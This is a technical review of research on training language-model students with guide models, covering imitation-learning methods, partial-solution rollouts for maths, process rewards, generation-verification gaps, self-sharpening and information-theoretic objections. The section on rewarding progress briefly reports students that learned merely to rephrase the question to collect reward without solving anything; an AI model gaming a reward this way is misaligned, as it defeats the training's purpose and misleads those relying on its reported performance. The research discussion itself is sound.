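Chang and colleagues tested their algorithms on three writing tasks, and the students scored well above the guide on all three. A student trained with plain PPO, which used none of the guide's text, did too. The results are good evidence that a student can surpass its guide when the reward comes from another source, but much weaker evidence that the guide helps. Later experiments with better-informed guides and harder tasks give stronger evidence that the guide helps, but most of them don't compare the student with the guide.

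### The 2023 experiments

In all three tasks, the guide was the SFT model from which the student started training. It generated text with nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold.

For the film reviews (IMDB), GPT-2 read up to 64 tokens of a review and wrote the next 48. The reward came from a sentiment classifier trained on the same collection of reviews. For CommonGen, T5-base had to write a sentence that used three to five given words, such as "dress", "perform" and "stage". The reward combined CIDEr-D and SPICE, which both measure similarity to human-written sentences. CIDEr-D counts shared word sequences, and SPICE compares the objects and relations that the sentences mention.

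The third task was to summarise Reddit posts in at most 50 tokens (TL;DR), with the six-billion-parameter GPT-J as the student. The reward came from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of summaries. This model predicted the human choice in 70% of test pairs. A separate model, Llama2-13B-chat, compared each student's summaries with the dataset's reference summaries, and the win rate is the share of these comparisons that the student won.

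Each of the first two tasks had three training runs with different random seeds, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across those runs. TL;DR had one run.

| Method | IMDB sentiment | CommonGen CIDEr-D | CommonGen SPICE | TL;DR reward score | TL;DR win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.55 ± 0.00 | 14.32 ± 0.15 | 31.73 ± 0.34 | 5.68 | 44.29% |
| PPO | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 16.91 ± 0.29 | 32.61 ± 0.06 | 6.01 | 54.25% |
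| PPO++ | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 16.94 ± 0.53 | 32.75 ± 0.21 | 6.11 | 55.01% |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 16.90 ± 0.09 | 32.44 ± 0.02 | 5.93 | 48.98% |
| LOLS | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 16.91 ± 0.22 | 32.80 ± 0.20 | – | – |
| D²LOLS | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 16.96 ± 0.18 | 32.83 ± 0.09 | – | – |

AggreVaTeD is the direct test of the guarantee that a student trained on the guide's advantage can beat the guide, and it beat its guide, the SFT model, on every measure in the table. But on IMDB and CommonGen, those measures are the reward or parts of it. Only the TL;DR win rate comes from a judge not used in training, and AggreVaTeD led by 4.7 points on it. The guide could have gained most of those points without training a student. When the SFT model wrote eight summaries and the reward model picked the best, the win rate was 47.60%, and the reward score of 5.98 was slightly above AggreVaTeD's.

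### What the reward explains and what the guide adds

PPO uses the outside reward without the guide's text, so its gain over SFT measures the effect of the reward, and any further gain from the guided methods measures the effect of adding the text. On IMDB, PPO raised the sentiment score by 0.42, and no guided method raised it further. On CommonGen, PPO raised CIDEr-D by 2.59 points over SFT, and D²LOLS added another 0.05, which is less than PPO's standard deviation of 0.29. On TL;DR, PPO raised the win rate by 9.96 points, and PPO++ added another 0.76.

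With only one seed, it is unclear whether the 0.76-point difference would appear again in a second run. The choice of test posts alone could produce a difference that large. If the judge evaluated all 6,550 posts in the test set, the difference between two win rates near 55% has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

Two other differences, both on SPICE, are larger than the seed noise. D²LOLS beat PPO by 0.22, more than twice either method's standard deviation and about a quarter of PPO's gain over SFT, while AggreVaTeD fell 0.17 below PPO. When the reward model picked the best of eight summaries from each trained student, PPO++ reached 60.30% and PPO 57.53%. This gap is the guide's largest contribution in these experiments, but it again comes from a single training run. There is no TL;DR result for D²LOLS, the method with the strongest theoretical case.

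Chang and colleagues also report that guidance narrows the gap between easy CommonGen prompts, which have three words, and harder ones. The evidence for PPO++ is unclear because the text lists it among the methods with a smaller gap, but the figure caption lists it among those with an evident gap.

The SFT row only approximates the guide's performance, because at test time every method chose among the 50 most likely tokens on IMDB and used beam search on CommonGen. This difference in decoding is unlikely to explain a jump from 0.55 to 0.97, but it could matter for smaller gaps. All the reinforcement learning methods also kept training on the human-written references through an extra term in the objective, so their lead over SFT may come partly from more supervised training.

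The TL;DR judge may also be unreliable. It gave GPT-J a win rate of 44.12% before any fine-tuning and 44.29% after supervised fine-tuning, although the reward score rose from 1.57 to 5.68. Either the fine-tuning barely improved the summaries or the judge could not detect its effect.

The paper also leaves it unclear whether the student or the guide wrote the openings for AggreVaTeD. It defines the mixing parameter as the share of openings (roll-ins) that the guide writes, and gives its value for TL;DR as 1.0. Taken literally, this means the guide wrote both the openings and the continuations, but the guarantee applies to openings that the student writes. This may only be a notation error, because the pseudocode for LOLS uses the corresponding parameter for the student's share.

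### Starting from summaries that people wrote

A guide that is a copy of the student can only provide openings that the student could once have written. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which has several of the same authors, replaces the copy with human-written summaries. Its method, DR-PO, cuts a human reference summary at a random point and has the student finish it. The reward again comes from a model fitted to human comparisons, and PPO updates the student. The student was Pythia 2.8B, the judge was GPT-4, and the win rate is again measured against the human references.

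| Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 ± 0.04 | – |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 ± 0.13 | 16.32 ± 1.46 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 16.84 ± 0.83 |

This experiment compares the student directly with its guide, because the references that supplied the openings are also the opponents. GPT-4 preferred the student's summary 70% of the time. PPO also beat the references, so the outside reward again accounts for most of the gain, but here the openings add 7.9 points over three seeds. DR-PO moved about as far from its starting model as PPO did, so its advantage did not come from moving further to raise the reward. Its summaries were also no more like the references than PPO's, scoring 33.68 on Rouge-1, a measure of shared words, against 33.73 for PPO.

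A second experiment varied the share of training texts that began from a reference. The win rate was 60.7% with none, 61.7% with a quarter, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all of them. These runs used one seed, and GPT-4 judged only 600 summaries per method, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. The upward trend is believable, but the dip at three quarters is probably noise.

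Beating the reference summaries means more when the references are good. Reddit users wrote the TL;DR summaries for their own posts, often casually. When the same student summarised news articles without further training, GPT-4 preferred its summary to the human one only 12.0% of the time. That was still better than PPO (8.5%) and a model fine-tuned on news summaries (10.5%).

The 2023 bound took the reward as given. The DR-PO bound also includes a term for the reward model's error, because it concerns the true reward while the student trains on a reward model. This term is larger when the starting data rarely contain the whole texts that a good policy would write. The data need to cover these whole texts, not just good prefixes, because people compared whole summaries, and a reward model trained without excellent summaries may not score them highly. The proof assumes that the reward model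 can represent the true reward and that people choose according to a known rule such as Bradley–Terry. It also assumes that the starting data come from the SFT model, whereas the experiments used human text.

### Starting inside a solution the student cannot find

In the writing tasks, almost every text earns some reward, so a student can improve without help. This is harder on mathematics problems when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm for these problems, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to one problem and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. If every answer is wrong, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem, so a guide should help most in this case.

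*BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows why starting partway through an expert's solution helps. If a solution needs $T$ steps and the student gets each right with probability $\epsilon$, the student earns a reward with probability $\epsilon^{T}$. If it starts from a partial expert solution with $\tau$ steps left, the probability is $\epsilon^{\tau}$. In the earlier example of 20 steps at one half each, starting with two steps left raises the chance from about one in a million to one in four. Once the student has learned the last steps, training can start it earlier in the solution.

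They also prove a version of this for a student that moves at random along a line, one place left or right at a time, and earns a reward for reaching position $K$. Without help, the student needs on the order of $K^2$ moves. Suppose an expert covers the distance in $T$ roughly equal jumps, each too large for the student to copy. If the student learns to reach the goal from the expert's last stop before it, then from the stop before that, and so on, it needs on the order of $K^2/T$ moves in total. For $K=100$ and $T=20$, that is 500 moves instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The theorem covers a simplified method that memorises each successful stretch.

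In the full BREAD method, the student first writes eight answers on its own. If all eight fail, BREAD divides an expert solution into ten parts and searches for an opening from which some of the student's answers succeed and some fail. The student learns from its own continuations of that opening, with rewards based on an answer key. The expert solution may come from the dataset or from a stronger model.

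| Student and test | GRPO | SFT on all expert solutions, then GRPO | BREAD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 0.590 | 0.774 | 0.788 | 0.818 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 0.681 | 0.846 | 0.843 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, NuminaMath | 0.347 | 0.242 | 0.361 | 0.368 |
| Qwen 3B, NuminaMath | 0.475 | 0.537 | 0.647 | – |

BREAD's gain over plain GRPO ranges from 1.4 to almost 20 points. Compared with students that had first imitated all the expert solutions, BREAD scored about the same on MATH and clearly higher on NuminaMath, where the smaller student did worse with imitation than without it. On 500 problems that a fine-tuned student had failed three times each, the other methods improved little or not at all, while BREAD's score on the held-out fifth kept rising.

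These results do not compare the student with its guide. The last column shows another student, distilled from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 with 800,000 examples, and the student trained with BREAD scored slightly below it.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that the student, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. Plain reinforcement learning eventually earned some reward on about 6% of them. Rewarding more varied tokens did not help, and mixing in easy problems made results worse because training kept improving performance on the easy ones. POPE puts the opening of a human-written or otherwise trusted solution in the prompt and asks the student to continue from it. It uses the shortest opening from which the student succeeded at least once before this training, and half the training prompts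 contain no opening.

It is not obvious why this training should help the student solve the problem without the human opening. PPO++ relies on the student sometimes writing a good opening itself, but this student would hardly ever write the human one. Qu and colleagues suggest that the student often restates and checks the opening's steps in its own words as it works, and so learns to succeed from points near the start that it could reach alone.

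They tested the idea by telling the student not to repeat or refer back to any of the opening. The student then solved more problems with the opening and fewer without it. This supports their explanation, because the instruction should have changed little if restating did not matter. However, the instruction may also have altered the student's reasoning in other ways.

The student trained with POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than one trained without guidance, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent contest problems (AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), it solved up to 58% with one attempt and 83% with 16, up from 48% and 77% before training. Part of this improvement over the untrained student comes from the outside reward rather than the guidance.

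Here the guide's text clearly contributes something that the reward alone did not. But on the training problems the guide is a correct solution, and no student can surpass that. Neither paper ran an experiment that could show a student surpassing its guide, which would require training the student on openings from a model that solves only some problems, then testing it on problems that model fails.

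### A guide's continuations as a reward for each step

The other half of the 2023 proposal, letting the guide finish what the student began, has developed into a way of scoring single steps. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, call the guide a prover. After each line of the student's solution they ask how much that line changed the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. The change is the prover's advantage $A^{\mu}$, and they add it to the student's own expected reward, so that step $a$ in state $s$ counts for

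$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a).$$

Running the prover at every step would be slow, so it writes many continuations beforehand. A program checks their answers against an answer key, and a second model, called a process advantage verifier, learns to predict the advantages. The reward is therefore still based on the answer key, not on the prover's judgment of the student's work.

AggreVaTeD trains on the guide's advantage $A^{\mu}$ alone, which Setlur and colleagues reject because it ties the student to the guide's level. Adding the student's own value gives something close to the mixture in LOLS and has the same weakness, that the two signals may conflict. In their theorem, the mixture's guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of $A^{\mu}$ across the steps the student might take, and shrinks when $A^{\mu}$ and the student's own advantage $A^{\pi}$ disagree. The theorem assumes exact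 values and a separate adjustable probability for every step, which no language model has.

The variance condition explains why a stronger prover can be a worse guide. If a prover always solves the problem or always fails, whatever steps it starts from, it gives every step an advantage near zero, whether the step was an insight or a restatement of the question. Setlur and colleagues vary the prover's strength by letting it make $K$ attempts and keep a correct one if there is any, which changes its success probability from $q$ to $1-(1-q)^K$. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability 0.05 after a poor step and 0.20 after a good one.

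| Attempts by the prover | Success after the poor step | Success after the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.999 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

The prover with four attempts separates the steps best. In experiments that used these scores to steer a search for answers, four attempts also worked best, ahead of two and 32. In the same kind of search, a 27-billion-parameter student did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with one of its own size.

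They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma students of 2 and 9 billion parameters on the MATH problems, with the fine-tuned 2B or 9B model as the prover. The 2B prover worked better for both students. Accuracy was more than 7% higher than for students trained only on a learned score for the finished answer, and training needed about a sixth as many samples.

Some runs rewarded students for a strong prover's chance of success rather than for the change in that chance. Those students learned to do nothing but rephrase the question. A strong prover could still solve it, so they received reward without making progress toward a solution.

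Setlur and colleagues report that both provers became weaker than the student within a few updates, and that the fixed verifier kept helping. So the student surpassed its guide, but this was easy for the 9B student with the 2B prover. The more useful finding is that a guide can speed up learning even after the student has overtaken it. The guide only needs to be more likely to succeed after the student's good steps than after the bad ones.

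### A guide with known faults

Most of these experiments don't control how bad the guide is. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (Kadkol and Wong, 2026) does, but its student is a small neural network rather than a language model, and it learns to move through a grid of rooms. The student must fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The guide is a program that Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote for the task. The environment rewards the student only for completing the whole task.

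The original program is optimal, so Kadkol and Wong damaged it by replacing one or two of its eight sub-skills with random actions. They first trained a network to imitate the damaged program and estimated the imitator's expected reward from each situation. The student started with those estimates, assigning the same value to every action in a situation. Its starting values therefore reflected how promising each situation was under the guide, without favoring the guide's actions. Early in training, the damaged program also chose up to a quarter of the student's moves.

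The experiment compares the student directly with the guide program over five seeds. On its own, the program earned a return of about 0.56 when its movement towards the door was random, and about 0.2 when its movement towards the box was random. The student surpassed it in both cases, reaching roughly 0.9, though in the second case only near the end of training. When the damage was to picking up the key or opening the door, the program still earned about 0.88, too close to the student's 0.9 to say that the student surpassed it. A student trained without a guide stayed near zero throughout.

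So the student needed this guide but could surpass it, even though the student saw only a small area in front of it and the program saw the whole grid. How the guide's knowledge reached the student also mattered. When Kadkol and Wong instead trained the student directly on the program's successful actions, its performance started well but fell to almost zero between 500,000 and a million steps. By two million steps, it had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 in the runs with one damaged skill. D²LOLS follows a similar order, but a grid with a handful of possible moves is very different from written language.

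## The argument that judging is easier than writing

In the experiments so far, the reward came from an answer key, a classifier or a model of human preferences. When it comes instead from the guide's own judgements of the student's text, the argument for improvement depends on the guide being able to recognise better answers than it usually writes. If it can, a model can even improve by acting as its own guide.

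### Why recognition may be easier

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a path through a network, where each point is an intermediate conclusion and each link is a valid inference. Writing a solution means finding a path from the question to the answer, while judging one means checking the links of a given path. With three plausible continuations at each of 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths, but judging any one of them takes only 20 checks.

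*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) calls this kind of advantage computational and distinguishes it from two others. The factual kind resembles recognising a name in a list after failing to recall it. To judge a name, a model only has to accept or reject it, but to write the name it has to get several tokens right in a row. The aesthetic kind appears when a model prefers a stronger model's text to its own but cannot write as well. Training on preferences between pieces of writing depends mostly on the aesthetic kind, which is the hardest to measure because there is no answer key.

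None of this guarantees that a particular model judges well. A model that reads a 20-step solution can miss the one bad step, possibly for the same reason it would have made the mistake itself.

### Filtering with an imperfect judge

Suppose the guide and the student each have a 30% chance of answering any given problem correctly. The guide accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the student gives 100 answers, the guide accepts 24 of the 30 right ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 24 of the 38 accepted answers, or 63%, are right. If supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answers reproduces that mixture, the student will be right more than twice as often as its guide.

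The guide only judges answers that the student writes. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by $0.8/0.2=4$. The odds go from 3:7 to 12:7, then 48:7, then 192:7, so the student's accuracy rises from 30% to 63%, then 87%, then 96%.

The later gains require judging errors to be independent, so that a wrong answer that passes the first filter has only a 20% chance of passing the second. Suppose instead that the guide's verdict on an answer never changes, so it always accepts the same 80% of right answers and the same 20% of wrong ones. The first round still gives 63% accuracy. The student then writes only answers that the guide accepts, so the second round removes nothing and accuracy stays at 63%. Accuracy can even fall if some wrong answers always pass while right ones pass only 80% of the time.

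If the guide made fresh errors each time it judged an answer, three rounds of training would be unnecessary. The guide could judge each answer three times and keep it only if it passed every time, which would multiply the odds by 64 and also give 96%. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses such a filter. The model checks whether the original question can be inferred from its answer, whether the answer contains errors, and whether it fully solves the problem. It repeats each check several times, and a single failure excludes the answer from training. Repetition removes errors that vary between calls, but not errors the model makes every time.

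The example also depends on the student's answers varying between attempts. If the student always solved the same 30% of the problems and never solved the rest, the filter would have no right answers to keep for the other 70%.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn the gain from one round into a definition. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true quality of the student's answers, and let $w(x,y)$ be the weight that guide $g$'s verdict gives to answer $y$. Reweighting the student's answers gives a new distribution, $\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto w(x,y)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, and the generation-verification gap is

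$$\mathrm{gap}(\pi,g)=J(\pi_w)-J(\pi).$$

For a filter, $w$ is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, $w=e^{r/\beta}$, so if the reference is the student's current policy, $\pi_w$ is the best student in the formula from the first section. In the example, the gap is 33 percentage points.

For a single prompt, where $u$ is the true quality of an answer, a line of algebra gives

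$$J(\pi_w)-J(\pi)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

The gap is therefore positive exactly when the guide tends to give more weight to the student's better answers. This condition is different from the guide being more accurate as a judge than as a writer. A guide that rejected everything would judge 70% of the answers in the example correctly but would be useless. A guide that accepted 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would judge only 68% correctly but would raise the student from 30% to 46%.

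Training also has to reproduce the reweighted distribution. If the new student's quality is within $\epsilon_{\text{update}}$ of $J(\pi_w)$, it improves by at least the gap minus $\epsilon_{\text{update}}$. Song and colleagues define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each prompt by the room left for improvement. In the example, the gain is 33 points out of a possible 70, or 47%.

They measured these gaps in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had only been pretrained. Each model wrote 128 answers to every problem and then judged them itself. They used an answer key only to measure the result. On school mathematics (GSM8K) and the harder MATH problems, the smallest models had no positive gap under nearly all judging methods, although they could solve some of the problems. When models reasoned before scoring an answer, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining,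 but the absolute gap did not.

Measured gaps were also far smaller than the one in the example. For Qwen-2 72B, three ways of judging gave gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.65 points.

Tests in which one model writes and another judges are more relevant to a student that is stronger than its guide. A more capable judge increased the gap for a given writer, but a more capable writer reduced it for a given judge because its mistakes were harder to detect. The gap was not always positive when a smaller model judged a larger one. A guide may therefore become less useful as its student improves, even if the guide's judgement doesn't get worse.

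Song and colleagues used two tasks to test whether the gap depends on how hard checking is. They expected little or no gap on trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset, because a model that has never learned a fact can neither state it nor check it. They expected a large gap on small sudoku puzzles, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The figures are for Qwen-2 models, in percentage points.

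| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 13.87 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 7B | 29.09 | 0.79 | 2.09 | −0.07 |
| 72B | 41.45 | 0.28 | 8.82 | 16.99 |

The trivia result matched the prediction. In sudoku, only the largest models had a real gap, but Qwen-2 72B's was big enough to almost triple its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that even checking a sudoku takes some reasoning, and that the smaller models had probably seen far fewer examples of checking sudoku than of checking mathematics in pretraining. They formed this explanation after seeing the results.

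When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. When the 7B model judged answers by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", the gap disappeared after one round. These results are much closer to the version of the example with fixed verdicts than to the one that reaches 96%. The answers also became less varied. Song and colleagues suspect that the models settled on wrong answers to some questions because they could not recognise rare correct ones.

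Some of the apparent improvement came from the models learning the answer format that the scoring program required, not from judging. This is why, after one round, the 7B and 14B models scored higher than their starting accuracy plus the gap.

### Using the model's own probabilities as the judge

A model can judge an answer without giving a verdict in words, because it assigns a probability to every complete text. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study training that moves a model towards the answers it rates most highly, which they call sharpening. In their main case, the rating is the log-probability of the whole answer, $r(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before training. Computing this for a finished answer is easy, but finding the answer with the highest probability is NP-hard in the worst case, so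 no known method is fast for every such problem.

Choosing the most probable token at each step does not reliably find the most probable answer. Suppose a model starts with $a$ 60% of the time and with $b$ 40% of the time. After $a$, it chooses evenly among ten endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 6%. After $b$, it writes one particular ending 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. The method starts with $a$, so it misses the 36% answer. Huang and colleagues prove that the method always finds the most probable answer when that answer has a probability above one half.

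If this rating is the reward, with the starting model as the reference, the formula from the first section becomes

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, training cubes the probabilities and rescales them, which raises the probability of the 36% text to about 95%. This has the same effect as lowering the sampling temperature, but on whole answers instead of single tokens.

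The cost depends on how often the starting model writes its own most probable answer, $y^{*}(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^{*}(x)\mid x)}\right].$$

If that answer has a probability of 1% on every prompt, the coefficient is 100, and on average it takes 100 samples to see the answer once. In the worst case, any algorithm that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to this coefficient. A simple method that draws many answers, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes on it comes close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on coverage, but only under further assumptions, such as that the most probable answer is clearly more probable than the second.

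These theorems concern reaching the most probable answer, which may be wrong. In Huang and colleagues' tests, correct answers were generally more probable than incorrect ones. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but beat token-by-token choice for only some. It reduced accuracy when the model was weak at the task, or when short, more probable answers displaced longer ones with useful reasoning.

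They then fine-tuned models on their own most probable answers to see whether training could make the gain permanent. They measured the improvement, averaged over three runs, against the original model's accuracy when it chose its answers token by token.

| Model | Task | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.24 ± 2.41% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.82 ± 0.64% |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic puzzles) | 12.46 ± 1.08% |
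| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.88 ± 5.55% |

The guide here is the student's own starting model, and the student surpassed it without an answer key in the reward. But Huang and colleagues chose these four combinations because filtering had worked well on them, and they report the best checkpoint from each run, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

### Why a reward model can extract more from the same judgements

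Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model that RLHF fits before reinforcement learning. It puts the student's implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the student directly to the comparisons. The unknown term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because it depends only on the prompt, which both answers share.

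Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both routes produce the same student under ideal conditions, where the reward model and the student can represent the same set of reward functions, the student can represent the best policy, and the optimisation is exact. In that case, training a reward model first has no benefit.

They still found a benefit in their experiments. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using human comparisons of summaries. The reward model and the directly fitted student started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons. In the two-stage method, the student wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the student to prefer the top one to the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, this student's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than the directly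 fitted student's, whatever the size of the dataset. A round of the two-stage method also improved a student that DPO had already trained, without new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues think the reward model helps because it has something simpler to learn. In a maze, the reward model only has to learn that routes reaching the exit without crossing a wall beat all the others, while a student fitted directly needs data showing the right turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning can work out those turns from the simple rule, so it has to consider only students that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas direct fitting has to search all possible students with the same limited data.

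Several results support this explanation. Reward models much smaller than the student chose summaries about as well as reward models of the student's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of posts the student practised on hardly helped, so the benefit does not seem to come just from more training text. If the explanation is right, the benefit should also disappear when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, the two-stage method added about one percentage point. When the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one, the method added nothing.

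The ROUGE-L test is less convincing than it looks, because a reward model would need to know the human summary of each post to judge by that measure. It cannot infer that summary for a new post, so the method may have failed because the reward model was inaccurate, whether or not judging was simpler than writing. The two-word test avoids this problem, although it also used comparisons by GPT-4o instead of people.

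The experiments in this study support a step in the larger argument, which is that a set of judgements can be used to train a better writer than fitting a model directly to those judgements produces. They don't compare either student with a guide that writes.

### Measurements in 2026

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on facts that receive different amounts of coverage online, including share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 with little reasoning gave the correct score 50% of the time. When judging scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. A filter with those error rates would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

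That calculation is optimistic, because the experimenters supplied the incorrect scores. A model may find its own wrong answers harder to reject, since whatever made it write an answer may also make the answer look right. Song and colleagues used the models' own answers in their trivia test and found almost no gap, so the two results don't contradict each other.

Davidson and colleagues also explain when to expect a gap between recognising facts and stating them. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, each paraphrased in ten sentences. All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could state them, and in most models this gap closed as they learned the facts fully. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the old ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. The commercial models showed a similar pattern. They could rarely recognise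 or state the most obscure facts, recognised moderately covered ones better than they could state them, and did both accurately for well-covered ones. More reasoning did not close the gap.

A further experiment replaced the answers to the invented facts with new ones. The models wrote the new answers but, when judging, accepted both the old and the new ones as correct. This kind of judging error is the same on every call, so repeated filtering would not remove it.

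*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence from mathematics against the assumption that judging a solution is easier than writing one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models, which are small and old by 2026 standards, either to solve problems or to judge their own solutions, using an answer key to determine the reward in both cases. They then tested how accurately each model judged another model's solutions.

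| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| 3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| 7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

Before training, the smallest model judged less accurately than a coin toss. Learning to solve problems barely improved its judging and made the 3B model a worse judge, so a guide does not automatically become a better judge as it becomes a better writer. Training models to judge did improve their writing. Averaged over six benchmarks, models trained only to judge scored 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on solving problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for models trained to solve them. The two skills are clearly related, but these gains did not come from the guide's own verdicts, because the models learned to judge from an answer key.

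### The data-processing objection

Information theory seems to rule out the whole idea. If $X$ is the truth about a task, $D$ is a body of data and $Z$ is a model trained on that data alone, the data-processing inequality states that

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No processing of the data can add information about the truth. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains repeatedly on its own output. Each version learns only from the one before, so its information about the truth can stay the same or fall but never rise. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) draws the sceptical conclusion that "closed-loop distribution matching is not itself an improvement operator".

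The inequality is correct, but the guide's own answers are not what limits the student. Write $Z_0$ for the student after pretraining, $L$ for the guide's verdicts and $S$ for any outside reward. Training has access to all three, so the trained student $Z$ satisfies

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Z_0,L,S)=I(X;Z_0)+I(X;L\mid Z_0)+I(X;S\mid Z_0,L).$$

The first term is what the student learned in pretraining, the second is its gain from the guide's verdicts, and the third is its further gain from the outside reward. There is no term for the guide's written answers because the student did not train on them.

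A guide's verdicts can carry much more information than its answers. Suppose a question has four equally likely options, so that settling it takes 2 bits of information. If the guide picks the right option 30% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the wrong ones, four answers together carry less than 0.04 bits about which option is right. If the guide instead judges each option once, with independent errors at the rates from the filtering example, its four verdicts carry about 0.79 bits.

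When a model is its own guide and there is no outside reward, its verdicts add no information beyond what its parameters already contain, so the last two terms are zero. Its accuracy can still rise, because the inequality limits information, not accuracy. For example, a model that answers every yes-or-no question wrong has all the information it needs to answer them correctly, and reversing its answers would raise its accuracy from zero to 100%. Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as a computation that makes hidden knowledge easier to use.

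*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes the reply further. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the best chess move from the rules alone. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, reached superhuman strength without using human games. By the usual measures it gained almost no information beyond the rules, yet it could play at a level that no real player can reach just by knowing the rules. The paper therefore proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Computation can increase this measure.

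AlphaZero also had an exact reward, because the rules determine who has won. A guide that judges essays or proofs has no such rule, and its mistakes can build up. Li, Sun and Deng describe a judge that was repeatedly trained on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer answers each time, until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. Freezing the judge would prevent this drift, but a frozen copy of the student's starting model adds no information that the student lacked at the start. New information must come from a guide that has learned something the student has not, or from a reward outside both.

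## Experiments in training on a model's preferences

To test whether a guide's judgements can train a student to write better than the guide, an experiment has to compare the student's answers with the guide's own, and a judge other than the guide should make the comparison. Few experiments meet both conditions. Most compare the trained student with the same student before training or with a student trained another way, and in some the guide judges the result.

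### From human judges to model judges

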